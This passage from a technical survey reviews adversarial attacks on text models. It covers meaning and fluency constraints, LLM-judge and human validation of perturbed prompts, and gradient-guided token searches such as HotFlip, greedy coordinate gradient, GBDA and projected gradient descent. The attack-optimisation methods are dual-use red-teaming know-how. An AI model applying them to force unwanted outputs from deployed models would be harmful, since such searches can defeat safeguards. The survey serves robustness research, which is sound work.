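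Long prompts make the problem worse, because one word is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tested a sentence of more than 40 words about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while a negation scored higher, at 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that antonyms cause similar trouble. The difficulty varies with the kind of change. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), reversing whether a statement was true misled embedding models in 29 per cent of cases, while replacing a word with a more general one misled them in about 9 per cent.

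The change from "2p" to "3p" depends on numbers, which encoders also represent badly. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) compared phrases such as "2 meters" and "7 meters" in 24 embedding models. Two of the most downloaded models placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, presumably because of the shared ".5". In 19 of the 24 models, similarity followed spelling more closely than quantity. On average, the models correctly identified which of two measurements was nearer to a third 68 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 54 per cent across 13 models on a retrieval test that depended on numerical details, where guessing would also give 50.

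One possible fix is to give more weight to the parts of the embedding that carry the neglected information. In the invented example, tripling the third number in every list lowers the changed question's cosine to 0.47 and raises the paraphrase's to 0.85. Cao learns similar weights for negation from triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation, and reports a significant improvement. The approach achieves little for quantities. When Opitz and Michail trained a linear model to reweight the differences between embeddings, accuracy on unseen pairs rose only from 67 to 68 per cent.

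### Entailment and language-model judges

A text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A poodle is asleep" entails "a dog is asleep", but not the other way round, so a check in one direction would let a search drop details. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, require both directions:

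Eq(x0, x) = 1 if x0 entails x and x entails x0, and 0 otherwise

The result is yes or no, so there is no threshold to set. Applying the check to questions takes some interpretation, because a question is neither true nor false. A natural reading is that a full answer to either the original question or the changed one must also answer the other.

Sharma and colleagues ask a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, to judge whether the new question means the same as the original. They instruct it to accept the new question only if it leads to the same correct answer, omits no key information, and adds only information that is important and doesn't contradict the original. The model should treat a request for percentage shares and a request for ratios as different questions.

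Liang and colleagues give their checker, GPT-4.1-Mini, five conditions:

- each question entails the other
- the new question adds nothing beyond the original and the answer options
- it omits nothing essential
- it keeps the original meaning
- it has the same correct answer

A rewording must pass all five conditions. The checker also sees the correct answer, which makes the last condition easier to test. "24 = 3p" fails that condition, however similar its embedding is. The checker compares each candidate with x0 rather than with the previous rewording, because small shifts could otherwise add up over many steps. In one sequence, "the wild progenitor of maize" eventually became a "historical plant" that was "the ancestor of modern maize".

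### Fluency is a separate condition

A prompt can keep its meaning and still be something that nobody would write, while "What is the value of p in 24 = 3p?" is perfectly fluent and asks the wrong question. Searches therefore test fluency separately, usually with perplexity. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/n) × sum over t of log P(xt | x1, …, xt−1) )

A text has a perplexity of 60 if a language model gives each of its tokens a probability of 1/60. Liang and colleagues measure perplexity with the small model GPT-2 and count only the excess above 60 as an error. They consider values over 100 typical of meaningless text.

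Those numbers don't apply to other set-ups. Liang and colleagues join all their prompts into one long text before scoring it, while Sharma and colleagues score each query separately. Sharma and colleagues report average perplexities from 65 to 204 for one method's rewordings of finance questions, though they consider that method's output comparatively natural. Short questions with unusual names are hard to predict even when they are well written.

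Grammar checkers look for specific errors. Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool, a free checker with thousands of hand-written rules, on texts before and after attacks. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 per cent of TextFooler's outputs and 32 per cent of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, cases of "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294.

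### Matching the thresholds to human judgement

Morris and colleagues sort the conditions on a perturbed text into four kinds: meaning, grammar, overlap with the original (including edit distance), and non-suspicion, which requires that a reader not suspect the text was changed. Non-suspicion depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

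They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge the output of the two synonym attacks. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each. The workers saw both versions of the text and rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed. The wording of the question matters because people asked whether two sentences are "similar" tend to say yes if the sentences share most of their words.

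For non-suspicion, workers saw original and altered film reviews in random order and guessed which were computer-altered. They were right 69.2 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that the changes were undetectable. They flagged 57 per cent of the altered reviews and 19 per cent of the originals. (Tonni and colleagues cite the 69.2 per cent as the share of altered reviews that people found suspicious, but that share is the 57 per cent.)

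To set better thresholds, Morris and colleagues first had people rate word pairs, which led to the minimum of 0.9 for word vectors. With that fixed, they generated examples at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ratings again. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning had survived. A version of TextFooler with both thresholds and LanguageTool added, but the same search procedure, gave these results against BERT classifiers:

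| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Success rate, before | Success rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (entailment) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

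The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word threshold had the largest effect. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, removing it raised the success rate from 10.6 to 52.9 per cent. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised the rate to 28.7 per cent, and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6 per cent.

The fall shows that most of the original successes depended on poor substitutions, but it doesn't show that the classifiers can withstand rewording. A minimum similarity of 0.98 also excludes many legitimate paraphrases. In Cao's example, none of the nine models scored the paraphrase above 0.95. The comparison is rough because encoders differ, but a threshold this high mainly suits searches that change only a small part of the sentence.

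The same study found that TextFooler's laxer constraints, rather than a better search, explained why its creators had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. Morris and colleagues ran both search procedures under the same constraints on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Under TextFooler's original constraints, its own search succeeded in 91.1 per cent of cases and GeneticAttack's in 95.0 per cent. Under the strict constraints, the figures were 10.6 and 12.0 per cent. GeneticAttack's search did slightly better both times but needed over 40 times as many queries.

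### How close do people find the two versions?

In 2025, Tonni and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers for a broader judgement. The workers saw an original text and TextFooler's version side by side, with the changed words in colour, and rated how close the two were from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average rating was 2.82 for 1,800 pairs of customer reviews from the website Trustpilot and 2.94 for 603 pairs of film reviews. Only 10 per cent of the Trustpilot pairs and 17 per cent of the film pairs received a 1.

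The researchers suspected that altered names, wrong word forms and foreign words would be especially jarring. Only altered names had a statistically significant effect, with an average score of 3.12. Together, the three kinds of change explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the scores, so other factors accounted for most of what people disliked.

Tonni and colleagues then banned all three kinds of change and generated new versions of the 449 Trustpilot texts that had scored 4 or 5. People rated 247 of the new versions closer to the original than the old ones, and the average score for the whole set improved from 2.82 to 2.54. That average could only improve, because the calculation kept whichever version had scored better. The new versions would also tend to score better by chance, because the old ones had been chosen for their bad scores, most of them from a single rater, and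 the comparison reused those scores. The bans probably help with cases like "porcelain", but how much they help is uncertain.

People also disagree with each other. When three workers rated the same pair, all three gave the same score for 14 per cent of the film pairs and 7 per cent of the Trustpilot pairs. In the first study by Morris and colleagues, about half of the ten raters chose the most popular of the five options.

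### Why a search finds the scorer's mistakes

A scorer that is right about most candidates can still be wrong about most of the successful ones. Suppose it accepts 1,000 candidates, of which 950 are equivalent to the original prompt and 50 have a different correct answer. If the model answers 2 per cent of the 950 wrongly, that gives 19 real failures. Suppose the model answers most of the other 50 correctly, but the experiment marks 40 of those answers wrong because they do not match the original answer. The search then finds 59 apparent successes, and 40 of them, or 68 per cent, are the scorer's mistakes, although 95 per cent of the accepted candidates were equivalent.

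Prompts with a changed meaning raise the loss, so any search that keeps the prompts with the highest loss will favour them, even without access to the scorer's internals. A search with many steps has more chances to find them, because each step starts from the prompts kept from the previous one.

Sharma and colleagues measured something close to this. Their search used gradients to swap tokens and accepted only candidates above a minimum cosine similarity. After the search, their judge checked the successful prompts. The two target models were small, with about a billion parameters each. The table shows success rates before and after the judge removed prompts that were not equivalent.

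| Minimum cosine | Gemma3-1B, before | Gemma3-1B, after | Llama3.2-1B, before | Llama3.2-1B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 15.4% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 92.3% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

Even at 0.99, the judge rejected three quarters of the successes on Gemma and four fifths of those on Llama. Sharma and colleagues chose 0.99 because it left the most valid successes, but the percentages are consistent with samples of only 12 to 15 questions per row, so the choice rests on one or two cases. The gap between "before" and "after" is too large to be due to chance, but part of it may reflect how weak the cosine test is on any candidate. Isolating the effect of the search would also require knowing how often the judge rejects candidates that pass the cosine test but don't make the model fail.

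### How far the judges agree with people

A language-model judge is also a fixed scorer, so its error rate matters. Liang and colleagues compared their checker with two annotators, both with at least undergraduate training in science or engineering. The checker accepted every pair that either annotator considered equivalent (recall 1.000). However, annotator A rejected 22.6 per cent of the pairs that the checker accepted, and annotator B rejected 32.3 per cent (precision 0.774 and 0.677). The published figures are consistent with a sample of 52 pairs in which the checker accepted 31, of which A rejected 7 and B rejected 10, or with a multiple of these counts.

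Papers often summarise agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The checker and annotator A agreed on 86.5 per cent of pairs. Given how often each said yes, chance alone would produce agreement on about 49.3 per cent, so κ is about 0.73. For annotator B it is 0.63. κ treats both kinds of error equally, so it does not show that all of this checker's errors were of the kind that inflates an attack's success. Liang and colleagues also report almost no equivalence errors in their final prompts, but the model that counted the errors had also filtered the prompts, so a low count was guaranteed.

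Sharma and colleagues had two annotators check 150 examples, and their judge's agreement with the annotators (κ) was 0.680 for one and 0.639 for the other. The annotators agreed with each other no better, at 0.634, so some of the disagreement comes from the question itself rather than the judge. One annotator rejected 18.5 per cent of the rewordings that the judge had accepted, and the other rejected 10.7 per cent. The judge also wrongly rejected 12 and 19 per cent of the pairs that the annotators considered equivalent.

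In some of the attacks that Sharma and colleagues show, the search seems to have changed the question's meaning. One question asked for the total number of shares of common stock. The search changed this to the "total number per share", which makes no sense. Another question asked for the best description of a tumour disease in Tasmanian devils. The new version asked for a "specific, modern biological classification", and the model's reply, a transmissible cancer, is a reasonable answer to that.

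### Cheap scores first, a strict check last

The main reason to use a weak measure is that it takes less computation. With the settings that Sharma and colleagues used, the token-swapping search tries 64 candidates per step for up to 100 steps, or as many as 6,400 for one question. Computing a cosine takes one pass through a small encoder, while a judge has to process a page of instructions each time. Sharma and colleagues therefore use the cosine to steer the search and count a success only if the final prompt passes the judge.

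The cosine similarity threshold for the quick first check should depend on the method. One paper sets it at 0.99 for token swaps but 0.8 for a method that rewrites whole questions, since a good paraphrase may have a much lower cosine similarity to the original than a bad substitution. The quick check only has to remove candidates that would clearly fail the strict check, which determines whether a candidate has kept the original meaning.

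If the strict check comes only at the end, a search can use its whole budget on a prompt that the judge rejects. Liang and colleagues avoid this by running their checker during the search, but the checker's mistakes then accumulate among the successful prompts. A different judge should therefore make the final decision, and people should review a sample of the successful prompts rather than of all candidates. If a search reports success on 40 per cent of questions and reviewers reject a quarter of the successful rewordings, the evidence supports a rate of about 30 per cent.

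## How can gradients guide a search over discrete text?

Limits on distance and meaning restrict which prompts a search may keep, but they don't show which ones are worth trying. If a prompt has L tokens and the model's vocabulary has V, there are V^L strings of the same length, or about 10^135 for 25 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000. At that size, replacing one token gives L × (V − 1) prompts, the 6.4 million mentioned earlier, and replacing two gives about 20 trillion.

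A small step along the gradient from one image produces another image. The gradient with respect to a token's embedding also gives a direction, but token embeddings are isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a step in that direction almost never ends on one. Some methods therefore use the gradient only to rank real tokens. Others search the space between tokens and convert the result back into text.

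### What is proved about the difficulty

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard, even for some classifiers with a convex output function. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Nobody knows a method that solves it quickly for every list. If each replaced word added a certain number to a classifier's internal total, and the classifier chose the wrong label only when the total was exactly 1,000, fooling it would mean solving a subset sum problem.

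*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later gave a proof for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Given a transformer, a set of questions with answers, and a target loss, the problem is to decide whether any string of limited length, placed in front of every question, brings the loss down to the target. This is NP-complete even for a single question, which means that checking a proposed string is easy but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Because the target doesn't have to be the lowest possible loss, settling for a good prompt instead of the best one doesn't avoid the difficulty.

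Both results are about the worst case. Yu and colleagues prove theirs by constructing a transformer that encodes a logic puzzle, and nothing suggests that trained models behave like that. The string in their proof also doesn't have to be close to an original prompt. With a fixed limit of one or two swaps, trying every possibility takes polynomial time, although 20 trillion prompts are still too many to test in practice.

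Greedy search makes the best single change, keeps it, and then looks for the next best. Lei and colleagues describe when this is guaranteed to work reasonably well. Let f(S) be the highest score the wrong label can reach if the search changes only the positions in the set S. The function f is submodular if a change helps less, or at least no more, when other changes are already in place:

f(S with i added) − f(S) ≥ f(T with i added) − f(T), whenever T contains all of S

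Under this condition, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best gain possible with the same number of changes. The condition fails if two changes have no effect separately but flip the answer together. Greedy search can then miss the pair, because the first change alone brings no gain.

Lei and colleagues proved the condition for two simple networks. One is a convolutional network with non-overlapping windows of words and non-negative final weights, and the proof covers only replacements that don't lower any filter's output. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit and positive weights. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover transformers or the recurrent network in their experiments, which had 512 hidden units. Even where the guarantee applies, 63 per cent of the best gain may not be enough to change the label.

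### Estimating every swap from one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a cheap way to rank all single swaps. Keep every token but one fixed, and treat the loss as a function of the embedding e at the remaining position. Let e_a be the embedding of the current token a, and g the gradient of the loss at that point. Close to e_a, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so

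loss(e) ≈ loss(e_a) + (e − e_a) · g

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Substituting the embedding of another token b gives

change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with g = (0.5, −1) and e_a = (1, 0). For a candidate at (0, −1), the difference is (−1, −1), so the estimate is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. For a candidate at (0, 1), the difference is (−1, 1), so the estimate is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. The first candidate is therefore the better choice for raising the loss, and the second for lowering it.

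Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has one entry per token, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. Their formula takes the slope of the loss with respect to the entry for b and subtracts the slope for a. By the chain rule, these slopes are e_b · g and e_a · g, so the formula gives the same number. Since e_a · g is the same for every candidate at a given position, multiplying the embedding table by g is enough to rank the candidates there. One forward pass and one backward pass therefore provide estimates for all 6.4 million swaps, while measuring the loss for each swap directly would take 6.4 million forward passes.

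HotFlip was built for a news classifier that reads characters. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" turned a 57 per cent prediction of "World" into a 95 per cent prediction of "Sci/Tech". HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of substitutions, since each later letter in the word moves one place to the right. It adds up the estimates for the series and divides by √(2N), where N is the number of substitutions, because the total would otherwise favour long series.

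To combine several edits, the method uses beam search, which keeps the b most promising texts after each edit and computes new gradients for them. With b = 10 and five edits, this takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. For a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 96, the same search would take about 480,000 forward passes if it tested every substitution exactly. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed changes to 10 per cent of the characters, and the search fooled the classifier on more than 90 per cent of texts, even when success required 90 per cent confidence in the wrong label. People's median accuracy at sorting the news items fell by less than two percentage points, so most of the altered texts kept their topic.

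### Where the estimate goes wrong

The straight line is accurate only near e_a, while the next token may be far away. For a smooth loss, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance. To continue the example, suppose the true change in loss is the estimate minus 0.4 times the squared distance, and add a third candidate close to the original token:

| Candidate | Squared distance from (1, 0) | Estimated change | True change |
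|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| (1.2, −0.2) | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −1.5 | −2.3 |

The candidate with the highest estimate actually lowers the loss. Lei and colleagues point out a further problem in real networks, which is that common activation functions such as ReLU have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. They also note that even synonyms may have embeddings far apart.

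They compared three ways of choosing word replacements for a convolutional classifier, all with the same lists of allowed replacements. The first relies on the linear estimate alone. The second is greedy search with the classifier's true score. The third, their own, uses the size of the gradient to choose which five words to replace and the true score to choose the replacements. With up to 20 per cent of words replaced, the success rates were:

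| Dataset | Linear estimate alone | Greedy search with the true score | Gradient for positions, true score for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The linear estimate was the fastest but by far the weakest. The combined method took a fifth to a third as long as plain greedy search. Its success rate was higher partly because the classifier, unusually, randomly switched off 5 per cent of its units during testing. This made the effect of replacing one word hard to tell from noise, whereas replacing five words at once had a clearer effect.

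### Greedy coordinate search

The usual fix is to use the gradient to pick a shortlist, then compute the true loss for each candidate on it and keep the best. Chan and colleagues did this in their comparison with random tokens. In the table above, a shortlist of two contains (0, −1) and (1.2, −0.2), and one forward pass for each shows that the second is better.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used this procedure to find prompts that help a model. It adds a few tokens to every input and improves them one position at a time. For each position, it ranks the whole vocabulary by the linear estimate, takes the top k tokens (10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments), runs the model on each and keeps the best. One batch of examples supplies the gradient and another supplies the true scores, so that a token isn't chosen just because it suits the first batch. On film reviews, the model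 RoBERTa reached 91.4 per cent accuracy with the resulting prompt and 85.2 per cent with one written by hand. The loss contained no term for fluency, and the winning prompt included the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

Reversing the sign turns the method into an attack. *PromptAttack* (2022) shortlists the tokens that it estimates will give the correct label the lowest log-probability. Greedy coordinate gradient, a version that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, considers all positions at once. For m positions, it makes m shortlists of k tokens each, tests some or all of the m × k resulting prompts, and keeps the best one. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compare 14 search methods at equal compute. They trace greedy coordinate gradient back through AutoPrompt to HotFlip and note that modest changes to the algorithm made a large practical difference.

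Testing the candidates takes most of the computation. With 20 positions and a shortlist of 50 tokens for each, one round needs a single backward pass but up to 1,000 forward passes. A shorter list saves time but relies more on the linear estimate. One experiment in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses a shortlist of one token (k = 1) because its vocabulary has only two tokens. A shortlist of two would contain every option, so the gradient would not affect which tokens are tested. The search stops when no candidate improves the objective, though changing two tokens together might still improve it.

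### Mixing tokens instead of choosing them

Continuous relaxation removes the jumps by letting each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens. If π is a list of V weights that add up to 1, the model receives the embedding

e(π) = π1 × e1 + π2 × e2 + … + πV × eV

For instance, mixing the token embeddings (1, 0) and (0, −1) equally gives (0.5, −0.5). No token has that embedding, but the network can still process it, and a small change in the mixing weights produces a small change in the loss.

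Guo and colleagues built their attack, GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), on this idea. For a text of n tokens, the search adjusts a matrix Θ with n rows and V columns. A softmax turns each row into probabilities by taking the exponential of each entry and dividing by the sum of the row's exponentials. At the start, the entry for the original token in each row is 12 or 15, and every other entry is 0. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of about 76 or 98 per cent, so the search starts close to x0.

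Sampling a token from these probabilities would block the gradient, because a small change in Θ usually leaves the sampled token the same and occasionally replaces it with another. GBDA therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax. It adds a random number G, drawn from a fixed distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to each entry and computes

weight of token j at position i = exp((Θij + Gij) / T) / sum over v of exp((Θiv + Giv) / T)

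Choosing the token with the largest Θij + Gij is equivalent to sampling from the probabilities. The formula smooths that choice, and the temperature T controls how much. For two tokens whose values after adding the noise are 2 and 1, T = 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while T = 0.1 gives the first token almost all the weight.

The resulting mixtures go through the target model and a language model, and the search minimises the average of

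margin loss + λ1 × (negative log-probability of the text) + λ2 × (1 − BERTScore)

The first term is the margin loss described earlier. The second penalises text that the language model finds unlikely, and the third penalises loss of meaning, using only the recall part of BERTScore with extra weight on rare words. The language model has to share the target's tokenizer, since both receive the same mixtures. For attacks on BERT, Guo and colleagues had to train a language model specially. The search takes 100 steps with ten samples each, then draws up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities, stopping when one fools the classifier.

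The attack cut a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1 to 3.5 per cent. In almost all the tests on three models, accuracy fell below or slightly above 10 per cent, and each attack took about 20 seconds. But one published example of a successful attack changes "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value" in an entailment task. That edit reverses the point of the sentence, so the model may have been right to change its answer. Because no check removed edits that changed the meaning, the 3.5 per cent figure probably overstates how well the attack works.

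### Moving an embedding and returning to the nearest token

A search can also optimise the prompt's embeddings directly, without requiring them to match real tokens. The simplest version replaces each embedding with the nearest token's embedding after optimisation. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, cite earlier work showing that this replacement greatly reduces a prompt's effectiveness.

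Returning to the nearest token after every step avoids finding out only at the end that the nearest token doesn't work, but the search can get stuck. In the two-number example, a step of 0.1 × g moves the embedding from (1, 0) to (1.05, −0.1). The nearest token is still the one at (1, 0), so the search returns there, and every later step repeats this.

Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, avoids the problem by keeping a continuous copy of each embedding. At each step, the software finds the nearest real token, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the continuous copy. After one step the copy is at (1.05, −0.1), and after a second it is at (1.1, −0.2). The token at (1.2, −0.2) is now the nearest, so the search moves to it. Wen and colleagues borrowed the idea from training networks whose weights can take only a few values, where small updates disappear in the same way if the software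 rounds after each one.

The nearest token may have an unsuitable meaning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, therefore restrict the choice to a list of typos, dictionary synonyms, or words that BERT represents similarly in context. For "experienced", the words from BERT include "encountered" when it is a verb and "skilled" when it is an adjective. Their search minimises

size of the shift in the embeddings + c × margin loss

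and then takes the allowed token nearest to each shifted embedding. It reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier for five-star reviews from 70.6 to 2.4 per cent while changing fewer than 5 per cent of the words. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) describes an alternative way back to text, in which the output layer of a masked language model (one trained to fill in missing words) converts the shifted embeddings into words.

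### Projected gradient descent over token probabilities

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, adjust the token weights directly, without a softmax or random noise. A gradient step can make weights negative or change their sum, so the method then projects each row back to the nearest valid set of weights. If a step leaves three weights at 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1, the projection subtracts the same amount from each, here 0.2, and sets anything below zero to zero. This gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1.

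The third token now has no weight. Geisler and colleagues consider this an advantage because it shortens the list of options. In one run, the projections reduced about 65,000 possible tokens per position to about 10. A second projection limits how evenly the remaining weight can be spread. It uses the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0 when one token has all the weight, and 0.42 for the weights above. If the maximum index were 0.3, the weights would move to about 0.82, 0.18 and 0.

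After each step, the software forms a real prompt from the token with the largest weight at each position and computes that prompt's true loss. The search returns the best prompt found, which may come from an early step.

There is some disagreement about the first projection. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), which is about choosing a model's output tokens, argues that straight-line distance is a poor fit for probabilities, especially when many should be close to zero. It recommends mirror descent, which measures distance differently. A common form multiplies each weight instead of adding to it:

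new weight of token j ∝ old weight of token j × exp(−η × slope for token j)

where η is the step size. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) uses this rule. It keeps all weights positive, so no token ever disappears completely. Whether that helps or hinders a search for adversarial prompts is a practical question, and the theoretical argument doesn't settle it.

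The method can also insert and delete tokens, which GBDA can't do. It gives each position an additional number between 0 and 1 and adds the logarithm of that number inside the model's attention layers. At 0, the logarithm is minus infinity and the token has no effect on the rest of the model, while at 1 the token has its full effect. The search can therefore add or remove a token gradually.

In tests of making a model produce a specified reply, Geisler and colleagues' method matched greedy coordinate gradient in as little as a tenth of the time. GBDA barely made the reply more likely. The search could fill part of the prompt with any tokens, so the result shows how fast the method optimises, not whether it can find small perturbations. Most of the improvement over GBDA came from working with the weights directly. Adding variable length and the Gini limit reduced the average loss from 0.092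 to 0.078, but the standard errors were about 0.01, so these two features may have contributed little.

### Returning to real tokens

A mixture of tokens can have a high loss even if none of its tokens do. With the invented loss from before, moving 31 per cent of the way from (1, 0) to (0, −1) raises the loss by 0.08. Choosing the token with the larger weight restores the original, with no gain. Choosing the other token lowers the loss by 0.3.

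GBDA is exposed to this problem because it optimises the loss of mixtures. A low temperature makes each mixture nearly a single token, but Geisler and colleagues point out that it doesn't force the underlying probabilities to favour one token, so the samples can still differ widely. Guo and colleagues accept that some samples will fail, so they draw more. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* avoids mixtures in the forward pass by giving the model the single token with the largest weight. The backward pass then treats that token as if it had been the mixture, a method called a straight-through estimator. The loss is always that of a real text, but the gradient is approximate because it ignores the rounding from mixture to token. PEZ makes a similar trade-off.

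Geisler and colleagues report that even a search checking real prompts at every step can go many steps without finding a better one, and that effective real prompts seem much harder to find than effective mixtures of tokens. A model's failure on shifted embeddings is therefore weak evidence that some real text would make it fail.

Real tokens can also change when a service tokenises the text again. If a search produces "jui" and "cy", for example, the service may split "juicy" into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2 per cent of tokens. If such errors were independent, a 50-token text would stay unchanged only about 36 per cent of the time. Most of their altered texts still fooled the classifier after retokenising, and they calculated all their accuracy figures on the retokenised text. Where the exact tokens matter, a search can decode and re-encode each candidate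 and discard those whose tokens change.

### Where the limits enter

A method that swaps real tokens can obey an exact limit. It counts the positions that differ from x0, and once the count reaches ε, it changes only positions that it has already changed. A relaxed method has no whole number to count. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, solve this with two sets of variables. Each position i has a switch zi, which is 1 if the search changes the token there and 0 otherwise, and a list of weights over m candidate replacements. The switches must satisfy

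z1 + z2 + … + zL ≤ k

During the search, the switches can take any value from 0 to 1. The software treats these values as probabilities when it samples a real text. Sampling each switch independently would keep the number of changes within the limit only on average, so the software still has to count the changes in the sampled text. Rounding the switches instead can also exceed the limit. Six switches at 0.6 add up to 3.6, which is within a limit of 4, but rounding them to 1 changes six tokens.

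The candidates come from a masked language model that reads the original sentence. Limiting the search to these candidates greatly reduces the number of variables. With 50 candidates per position, a 25-token text needs 1,275 variables, whereas a matrix over a vocabulary of 256,000 needs 6.4 million. On short film reviews, Hou and colleagues report a success rate of 93.5 per cent in an average of 3.65 seconds, compared with 85.7 per cent in 11.44 seconds for GBDA. The altered texts were also somewhat more fluent, with an average perplexity of 266, compared with 314 for GBDA.

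| Method | Limit on the amount of change | Limit on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Maximum number of edits | Filter on each replacement word |
| Greedy coordinate search | Count of changed positions | Shortlist only allowed tokens, or reject candidates |
| Guo and colleagues | None, but the search starts near x0 | BERTScore penalty |
| Wen and colleagues | Fixed number of tokens to optimise | Nearest token from a chosen list |
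| Wang and colleagues | Penalty on the shift in the embeddings | Nearest token from an allowed list |
| Geisler and colleagues | Choice of positions that may change | None in their tests, but disallowed tokens could have their weight fixed at 0 |
| Hou and colleagues | Sum of the switches | Candidates from a masked language model |

Strict limits on word substitutions can leave few successful attacks. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to whole words, they required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original and an embedding with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the original's. They also banned changes to common function words. With one or two swaps, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2 per cent of those it had classified correctly. Looser limits allow more attacks to succeed, but they can also allow changes in meaning. For example, a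 masked language model might well output 3 as a replacement for 2 in "24 = 2p", so the final prompt must still be checked for equivalence to the original.

### Predicting the gradient

All these methods need a backward pass to compute the gradient, which takes time and memory. In May 2026, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replaced it with an estimate from the forward pass. They run the model on a set of training prompts and record the numbers inside one of its layers, h, together with the true gradient. A linear regression then finds a matrix A and a vector b such that

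gradient ≈ A × h + b

For a new prompt, the software runs the model only as far as that layer and applies the formula. On the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, this raised the rate of one-step embedding perturbations from 5.1 to 60.5 per second. The success rate fell from 12.6 to 6.8 per cent, but successes per second still increased about sixfold.

Greedy coordinate gradient uses the prediction only to shortlist candidates, then chooses among them by their true loss. Success rates were about the same as with exact gradients, and the number of successes per second roughly doubled wherever the search succeeded. The gain is smaller than for one-step perturbations, presumably because most of the time is spent testing candidates, which still requires the full model.

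Fitting the regression took between 159 and 260 seconds in one experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, and the method saved time overall only after about 1,300 to 2,100 prompts. Fitting also requires exact gradients for the training prompts, so someone without access to the model's internals can't use the method. A new model, objective or type of prompt may require a new regression.

A rough prediction works as well as the exact gradient, which suggests that the shortlist doesn't have to be very accurate if the search uses the true loss to make the final choice. However, the experiment doesn't show how much the prediction contributes, because Ciosek and colleagues compared their search with unoptimized random strings. They acknowledge that this is not the same as drawing the shortlist at random and then choosing by the true loss.

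## How is the search done without gradients, and how much do gradients help?

A searcher who can't compute gradients can still change a prompt, run the model on it and see whether the loss has risen. Each run counts as one query. Queries take time and often cost money, and there are millions of ways to make a small change to a single prompt. Most methods therefore use their first queries to find the words that most affect the loss, then try replacements only for those words.

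Nearly all the methods below need the probability of the right answer after each query, so they require grey-box access.

### Removing words to find the important ones

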